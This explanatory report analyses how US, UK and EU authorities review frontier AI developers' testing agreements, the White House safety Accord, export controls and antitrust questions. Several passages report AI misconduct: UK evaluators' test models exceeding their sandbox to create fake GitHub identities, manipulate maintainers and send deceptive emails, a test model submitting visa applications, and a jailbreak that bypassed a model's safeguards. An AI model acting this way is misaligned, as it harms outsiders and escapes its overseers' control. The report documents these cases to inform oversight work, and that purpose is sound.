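# Independent government review of frontier AI developers' agreements: credibility, investor confidence and capture risk

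## What agreements do frontier AI developers make, and what does it mean for a government to review them?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (also called SpaceXAI). These companies make agreements with governments, chiefly to let officials test their models and to keep certain safety controls. They also make agreements that change who owns or controls them, and public authorities have a legal say over some of these. Since September 2026, the heads of three of the companies have called on the industry to slow development, which may require agreements between competitors.

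In a government review, a public authority examines such an agreement, or the models and conduct it covers. As of early December 2026, the United States relies mainly on voluntary agreements, while legislators are considering several competing proposals for a firmer system.

### The public bodies

The American body that tests frontier models is a small center inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, ranks above it politically. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026),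 the task force was created on October 4, 2026, and its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days.

Other American officials have legal powers that CAISSI lacks. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce competition law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, which is why the attorneys general of Delaware and California were involved in the restructuring of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

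The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviews mergers. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand information from providers, and the Commission can fine those that break the rules.

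### Four kinds of agreement

A testing agreement lets a government body evaluate a developer's models before or after release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A Commerce Department spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continue under updated memoranda of understanding.

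Safety commitments are promises about how a developer will run itself. The main American example is the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories only partly overlap with the companies that have testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies that the Commerce Department named in May.

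Agreements over ownership and control include mergers, foreign investments and changes of corporate form. The developer's counterpart is often a private investor, and the state is involved because a statute gives some authority a role in the decision. If a foreign investment creates a security risk, for instance, CFIUS can require a mitigation agreement, a contract that obliges a company to take or avoid certain actions.

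A pacing agreement would commit competing developers to slow or coordinate the development or release of more capable models. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow capability development until safety research can catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, identifies the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, as the main legal obstacle, because a court could see such an agreement as one between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the antitrust problem in June, after Anthropic floated the idea of a coordinated and verified pause. Private plaintiffs allege in a lawsuit that a slowdown agreement already exists and could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made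 illegal agreement*, 2026).

| Agreement | Parties | Reviewer | Legal force of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | A developer and a government testing body | CAISSI in the US, UK AISI in Britain | None over release; the developer chooses what to do about the results |
| Safety commitment (the Accord) | Six companies and the White House | An auditor that each company hires; the Super Intelligence Force follows progress | None; a breach carries no penalty |
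| Ownership and control | A developer and its investors, buyers or parent nonprofit | CFIUS, competition authorities, state attorneys general | Statutory; authorities can seek binding conditions or oppose the deal |
| Pacing agreement | Competing developers | Antitrust Division, FTC, courts | A Justice Department letter gives only its present intention; a court judgment binds the parties |

Legal power and technical knowledge usually belong to different government bodies. In the United States, the officials who can delay a transaction or sue over an agreement do not test models. That work is done by CAISI, which has no power to delay a transaction. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because the AI Act gives it both enforcement powers and the job of evaluating models.

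### What "review" can mean

The word covers three separate acts, and a good result in one leaves the others open.

Judging a model is a technical matter of testing what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the model's underlying capabilities.

Judging an agreement's terms before it takes effect is mostly legal and economic work. An antitrust lawyer who reviews a draft pacing agreement, for example, assesses how it would affect competition. Someone else would have to judge whether the safety research that the slowdown is meant to allow time for will succeed.

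Checking compliance comes later and means determining whether a company did what it promised. This depends heavily on how the promise is worded, as a former CFIUS official argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, a CFIUS mitigation agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put controls in place. A government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a sentence. Better drafting would not be enough for AI, though, because a promise to monitor models for dangerous behavior is only as good as the monitoring, and the compliance checker has to do technical work again to assess that.

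The outcomes of review also differ in legal effect. An approval is a decision under a statute that conduct may go ahead, and it changes the parties' legal position. In antitrust, the strongest form would be an exemption passed by Congress, which would take conduct outside the reach of the antitrust laws to whatever extent Congress chose. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* stresses that companies should not confuse such an exemption with agency guidance, safe harbors, advisory opinions or enforcement discretion, all of which are weaker. It also reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that developers need an exemption to cooperate on safety.

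A non-objection is an authority's statement that it does not currently intend to act. The standard example is the business review letter. According to the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?*, anyone concerned about whether planned conduct is legal can request one. The department has no authority to give advisory opinions to private parties, so it states its enforcement intentions instead, according to its *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*. The Antitrust Division may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it does intend to, or that it declines to state its intentions.

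Even a favorable letter has a narrow scope. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), it covers only the Division's intention on the date of the letter, and the Division "remains completely free" to act later. If another agency must also approve the conduct, the parties may not present the letter as proof that the Division sees no competitive harm worth that agency's attention. Requesting a letter also does not excuse a company from notifying the authorities of a merger. Because the letter covers only the Division's own plans, it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in the September suit.

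A published finding does not change anyone's legal position. If CAISSI found that a model gave real help to someone making a chemical weapon, the developer could still release it; NIST expects the testing agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". A finding has an effect when customers, legislators, investors or other readers act on it, and they can read only what the reviewer publishes. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described CAISSI as having stopped publishing its research, a change that Congress had begun asking about in August. Officials and the developer may still learn the results in private, but other people can't easily tell whether an unpublished evaluation took place.

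### One model release

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model in February 2027. CAISI could evaluate it beforehand under the testing agreement, in a classified setting if necessary, and UK AISI could run its own tests. The voluntary federal process for examining frontier models before release, which the president ordered in June 2026, might also apply. Outsiders had little way of knowing what that process involved. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had finalized the framework in August but had not released it.

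The Accord adds private oversight. OpenAI should by then have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety, and its board committee should have met to review compliance, according to the timetable in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If OpenAI offers the model in the European Union, the AI Office can examine whether the company has met its duties under the AI Act.

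Other reviews would depend on the surrounding deals. If OpenAI agreed with Google or Anthropic to delay the model, the Antitrust Division could investigate the delay and private plaintiffs could sue over it. If a foreign investor had taken a stake to help pay for the computing, CFIUS might review the investment without examining the model. None of these federal reviews would end in a license to release the model.

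### Independence and credibility

Independence has four parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others.

The Accord does little to ensure that auditors are independent of the developer. According to the National Law Review, it sets no standards for who counts as an independent auditor and gives the government no role in choosing or approving one. A company may therefore hire and pay its own auditor. According to the same article, such an auditor can still do meaningful work if safeguards protect the auditor's judgment and the scope of the audit.

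The public testing body's independence from the government of the day is a separate matter, and it looks vulnerable. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former government officials told AP that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone there could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and money. Both could be right, since a reviewer can gain funding and still become more obedient.

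CAISSI is publicly funded, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it tests. But it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and a reviewer that cannot afford its own specialists and equipment will rely on other people's.

Developers most directly control access to evidence. AP notes that they can limit outside evaluation firms' access or do without those firms. Amodei's proposal would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access to a developer's systems, similar to an employee's. Evaluators would be able to see much more, but the developer could still end the arrangement as long as it was voluntary.

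A finding is credible if outsiders have reason to believe it. Independence helps but does not guarantee credibility, because an independent reviewer may lack the skill to find a fault or may publish a verdict without the evidence needed to check it. An auditor paid by the company it reviews could still earn some credibility by publishing its methods and enough data for others to repeat the work. The summary of the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and it is reasonable to hold reviewers of AI to the same standard.

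Meeting that standard is hard because the reviewer needs expertise and information that the reviewed companies largely hold. AP compares this with car safety, where a federal agency runs cars into walls, analyzes the results, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Before release, a frontier model is on the developer's systems, and the government can test it only if the developer provides access. Even with access, the reviewer may need more than the final output. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), told AP that an agent can book the right flight and still have made a serious mistake on the way, which only the full record of its steps would reveal. Developers keep that record for their internal agents.

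Expertise is also hard to come by. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was CAISI's director for only four days in April 2026, according to Axios. The center has turned to a private company, Scale AI, for test material. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the partnership's first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much help models give with knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale's staff worked on it with the center and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models.

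Hiring from the industry and borrowing its tools are sensible ways for a small office to learn quickly. They also give the industry influence over what the reviewer knows and looks for, which can lead to regulatory capture, where a public reviewer comes to favor the interests of those it reviews. A government could instead train its own specialists and take legal power to demand models and records, but that requires appropriations and a statute.

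## How do governments test models under agreements with developers?

CAISI and UK AISI need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Outsiders know about the American agreements mainly through press releases. In June 2026, however, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after launch. The department relied on export law, which is separate from the testing agreements.

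### The American agreements

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 were memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Such a memorandum sets out how two parties intend to work together and is usually not enforceable in court. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the memoranda with SB 1047, a California safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision. Developers would have faced penalties for breaking the state law, but not for departing from a voluntary memorandum.

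The memoranda gave CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service noted that the memoranda did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. The public learned of some results from the companies being tested. NIST (2025) reported in September that CAISI and UK AISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, and it referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed.

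When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it disclosed that it had renegotiated its first two agreements. It said the changes aligned them with the Commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. NIST did not specify which clauses had changed. All five agreements cover joint research as well as testing. Evaluators from other agencies may also examine the models, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

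Six days later, the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error page and then to CAISI's site. The text survives in a NIST email bulletin.

The agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how long before release a developer must provide a model, whether CAISI may publish what it finds, or how much notice a company must give before it withdraws. This makes it hard to judge how useful the testing is. For example, "pre-deployment evaluation" could mean a week with a nearly finished model or three months with an early version. These give evaluators very different chances of finding a problem and developers different chances of fixing it.

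### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. It is a reduced version of a plan that the White House scrapped in May, and a draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, concerns cyber capabilities, chiefly a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Officials must develop classified tests of these capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. A model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons but was mediocre at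 hacking would presumably fall outside the definition.

CAISI handles the government's existing agreements with developers, but it has no role of its own in the new review under this part of the order. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead that review, and they consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the government helps to choose and that get early access so they can strengthen their defenses. The order sets no interval between that limited release and a public launch.

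The order does not cover what happens after an adverse finding. Officials cannot use its provisions on frontier models to create a mandatory license or "preclearance" for new models, so the developer remains free to release. But the agencies keep all their other legal powers. The order gives nobody a right to sue the government for failing to follow it, and it provides no appeal for a developer that disputes the NSA director's designation.

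According to the Congressional Research Service, the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risk.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

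The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export license for a particular activity. The department sends such letters fairly regularly and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Most have concerned sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. This one required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It did not cover American users, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

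The letter therefore had a statutory basis, though it is doubtful that the statute authorizes so much. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also allows the department to require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

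Both grounds are hard to apply to a chatbot. Fable 5's users send requests to a server and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model. The department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. The department had also never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule had covered only model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

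The letter's geographic reach was also new. The military intelligence rule concerns specific countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. That worry would support a license requirement for users in China or Russia much better than one for an engineer in Canada.

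Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented the company. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the department had the power it claimed, and it would not prevent a second letter.

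The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic maintained that the technique allowed only routine defensive work. In its own tests, much less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the single attack demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. The government was better placed to test it independently, but it published neither the order nor its reasons at the time.

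The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended 18 days after the model was withdrawn.

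Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company added that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the main public evidence of CAISI's technical judgment, and it comes from the company whose product was under review. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear why the government kept the model off the market until Anthropic had improved them. CAISI may have attached conditions to its praise or tested something narrower, but nobody can check without its report.

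According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick described the outcome as the result of work to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Legally, he had withdrawn a license requirement he had imposed himself. Still, "approve" is a striking word for a Commerce secretary to use, because an executive order four weeks earlier had said that its provisions on frontier models could not be read as authorizing preclearance.

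### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the design but did not disclose the document, the tests or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to the arrangement.

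Most of the detail comes from press reports and unnamed people, collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). They describe a framework for models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, present national security risks and are closed-source, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's service. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If the reports are right, the framework differs from the text of the order, whose test covers only cyber capability and does not distinguish between closed and open models.

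Companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early versions. The government would then examine something close to the finished product, but a serious finding would arrive when launch was near and a fix was expensive. A mixed group of administration officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge. Models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a real constraint, since developers use unreleased models internally and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

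The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some observers told Nolan that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders by giving them fewer hurdles. It also excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA anyway. The government can test an open-weight model without permission after release, and Axios noted in May that CAISI had already published an evaluation of DeepSeek. But by then nobody can recall the downloaded weights, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. Review before release would therefore be most useful for American open-weight models.

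The document was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported. According to CNA, the White House's December 3 meeting with developers was about the Accord. The August accounts remain the fullest description of how the review is meant to work.

### A review from submission to release

For a closed-source model with strong hacking abilities whose developer decides to take part, the order's text and the August reports suggest the following sequence.

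1. The developer asks whether its model is a covered frontier model. It could decline to ask, and the order gives officials no means of demanding the model.
2. Officials run the classified tests and the NSA director makes the designation. They share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so the developer may not learn why its model qualified.
3. The developer provides access for up to 30 days. Officials can cause delay here, because the order does not fix when the period begins or what happens if they have not finished by the end.
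4. Officials tell the developer about any problems. They can advise it to strengthen a safeguard or postpone the launch. The developer decides whether to do so.
5. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who receive the model first. Officials can cause a second delay by asking the developer to keep the model at this stage for longer.
6. The developer releases the model to the public. To stop it, the government would need a power from outside the order, such as an export control letter, and would have to defend that power if someone sued.

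Something close to the fifth step happened before the framework existed. On June 26 a developer that Mayer Brown does not name announced that it had previewed its new models to the government. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability within weeks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same period, evidently the same case.

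The government appears to have made a request, and OpenAI complied. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had shown its power over a model already on sale. De Mooy, an AI policy researcher, thinks developers probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same point more harshly in Fortune, calling the process a "de facto licensing regime". A gradual release also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model to find them. OpenAI may have wanted one for that reason, so its agreement alone does not prove that it was under pressure.

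### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI's handling of a set of cybersecurity evaluations from July 2026 shows how much a public tester can disclose. Nolan summarizes the results.

The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off important cyber-safety classifiers. The models were supposed to work within a test environment, but they took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub, tried to manipulate maintainers of real software projects, and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

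In these conditions, both models acted against outsiders whom nobody had asked them to target, and the researchers say that they still don't fully understand why. The counts, 17 against two, don't measure how much more dangerous Mythos 5 is. The institute explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors rather than separate incidents, so one bad run could account for many of them. A comparison would also need the number of runs for each model. Because the classifiers were off, the figures can't show how often customers would see such behavior.

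The disclosure also reflected badly on the institute, whose test had let the models reach the public internet without enough monitoring to stop them in time. The institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. By reporting its own failure, it gave readers some reason to believe its other findings. But it may have had little choice about disclosing the failure, because real people had received the emails and GitHub knew about the accounts. Readers also can't tell from one candid report how many evaluations the institute has kept private.

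Even so, the public knows more about the British tests than about the American tests of Fable 5. The information available on the British tests includes the names of the models, the conditions, a count of the actions and an admission of what remains unexplained. The public's only information on CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards is a favorable phrase in a company blog post. In June, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

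### Should the criteria be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A test loses its value once developers can train on the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made this point to FedScoop about the company's chemistry benchmark, which it keeps private so that no model has seen the questions. The risk is greater in cybersecurity, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help someone else do it.

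Developers also need to protect trade secrets, and would be reluctant to lend unreleased models without the confidentiality and intellectual property protections that the executive order requires. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government store of model details and data on cyber threats would attract attackers.

De Mooy accepts most of this. She considers pre-release review reasonable and agrees that some technical detail should stay classified. But she objects that the government has also withheld information it could safely publish, including the types of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the range of possible outcomes. Export controls offer a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that made a product subject to controls, but kept its assessment methods classified.

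The precedent fits AI imperfectly because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key in advance, while a developer learns how well a model can hack only by training and testing it. Several laws and bills instead set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can plan in advance. The threshold in California's SB 1047 was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. Computation is a poor guide to danger, though, because better algorithms achieve more with less of it and later fine-tuning can add abilities with little extra computation. De Mooy would use a published number only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical parameters that concern it in a temporary category of its export control list.

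De Mooy also wants a fixed maximum period for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Every decision would come with written reasons and a right of appeal. Each year the government would publish the number, length and results of its reviews. The arguments for secrecy are weak when applied to annual totals. With so few frontier developers, a single adverse result might be easy to trace to one company, but the government could delay publication until after the model's release.

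According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", and those who work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. De Mooy adds that the government has published no criteria for joining the roughly 100 organizations with early access to the most capable models, so a small firm or a university has no basis on which to apply. There is no clear evidence so far that customers have changed suppliers because of the framework. Publishing eligibility rules would address much of the concern without revealing any test.

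Anthropic, one of the strongest supporters of openness, asked for a "durable, transparent process" after the suspension. It noted that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass of a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on, and it has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the June episode, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The criteria may be sensible, but they would be used to judge the models of the companies writing them. Outsiders cannot compare them with an official standard while the government keeps its own criteria secret.

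## Who checks that developers keep the safety commitments they sign?

In the United States, developers mostly check themselves. Each signatory of the White House Accord hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, and no federal agency is required to examine the results. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misled the public about its safeguards, but its usual remedy for a first offense is mild. The European Union has stronger powers, since its officials can demand documents from the same companies and fine them.

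### What the companies signed

The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The layers are:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
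2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and ensures that the company acts on them.

Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, criticized the words "believe" and "should." In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he notes that the companies use the firmer word "will" only near the end, where they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

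The text contains one other firm phrase. The signatories wrote that, whether or not anyone requires the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that did nothing would struggle to claim later that it had only expressed an opinion, but it could still argue about what counts as a "robust" control.

Some accounts describe the Accord as promising more than its wording supports. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports a promise to let outside experts work inside the companies during development and raise the alarm about problems. The quoted clauses mention only an auditor or evaluator, so an annual visit from one would satisfy them. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators separately, earlier in September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also called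 for a slowdown in development two weeks before he signed the Accord, but the Accord doesn't include one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump told reporters at the signing that the companies "have to self-police". He expected a committee of about 10 people to watch over the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

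The Super Intelligence Force followed on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

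The leaders know finance and technology companies well. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton's time at the commission is the most relevant experience because it oversees what public companies disclose and how accountants audit them. None of the four profiles mentions work evaluating AI models.

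The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, ending on February 12, 2027. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The leaders also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

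That week they warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require developers to report breaches, which suggests that reporting to the task force is voluntary for now. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. A president can also easily dissolve a task force.

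### The dates set in December

On December 3, members of the task force met representatives of all six signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA (2026) reports the dates the White House announced afterward.

| Date | Milestone | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" |
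| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The companies "committed" |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do so |

The board meeting is the only milestone that companies aim for rather than commit to, so missing it would not break a commitment. This is odd, because a company has more control over when its directors meet than over almost anything else in the Accord. Perhaps some companies need to find independent directors first.

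Another problem is that the auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. They could use the time to help write the standards, but they would then be assessing work they had helped to design. The White House statement also leaves unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own. If each writes its own, a company could pass its audit by setting low standards.

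The companies agreed to announce only the process for putting the controls in place. They could meet every deadline without telling the public who their auditors are or what the auditors may see.

### The Accord against the CFIUS standard

CFIUS also negotiates safety promises, and it has more leverage than the White House had in September. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can make its approval depend on a mitigation agreement or recommend that the president block the deal. The investors want to close their deal, so they have a reason to accept strict terms. The six companies at the White House could have refused to sign and kept selling their models.

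The legal standard for such agreements is that they be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin compared the Accord as a whole with this standard and found that it leaves the necessary work to others. Its individual clauses don't all fail in the same way.

The clause on internal controls addresses real dangers, including the kind of hacking that AI agents carried out in the summer of 2026, but compliance would be very hard to verify. According to Nautilus, AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that the Accord neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. A clause written to the CFIUS standard might require a company to log every connection a model makes to the internet during training and to report unapproved ones within a day. An inspector could then compare the logs with the reports.

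An internal team is easier to verify, since a company can show who leads it and how many people work on it. Its effectiveness depends on its authority, and the Accord does not state whether the team can stop a training run or delay a launch. Without that right, the team has to persuade managers who may be under pressure to ship.

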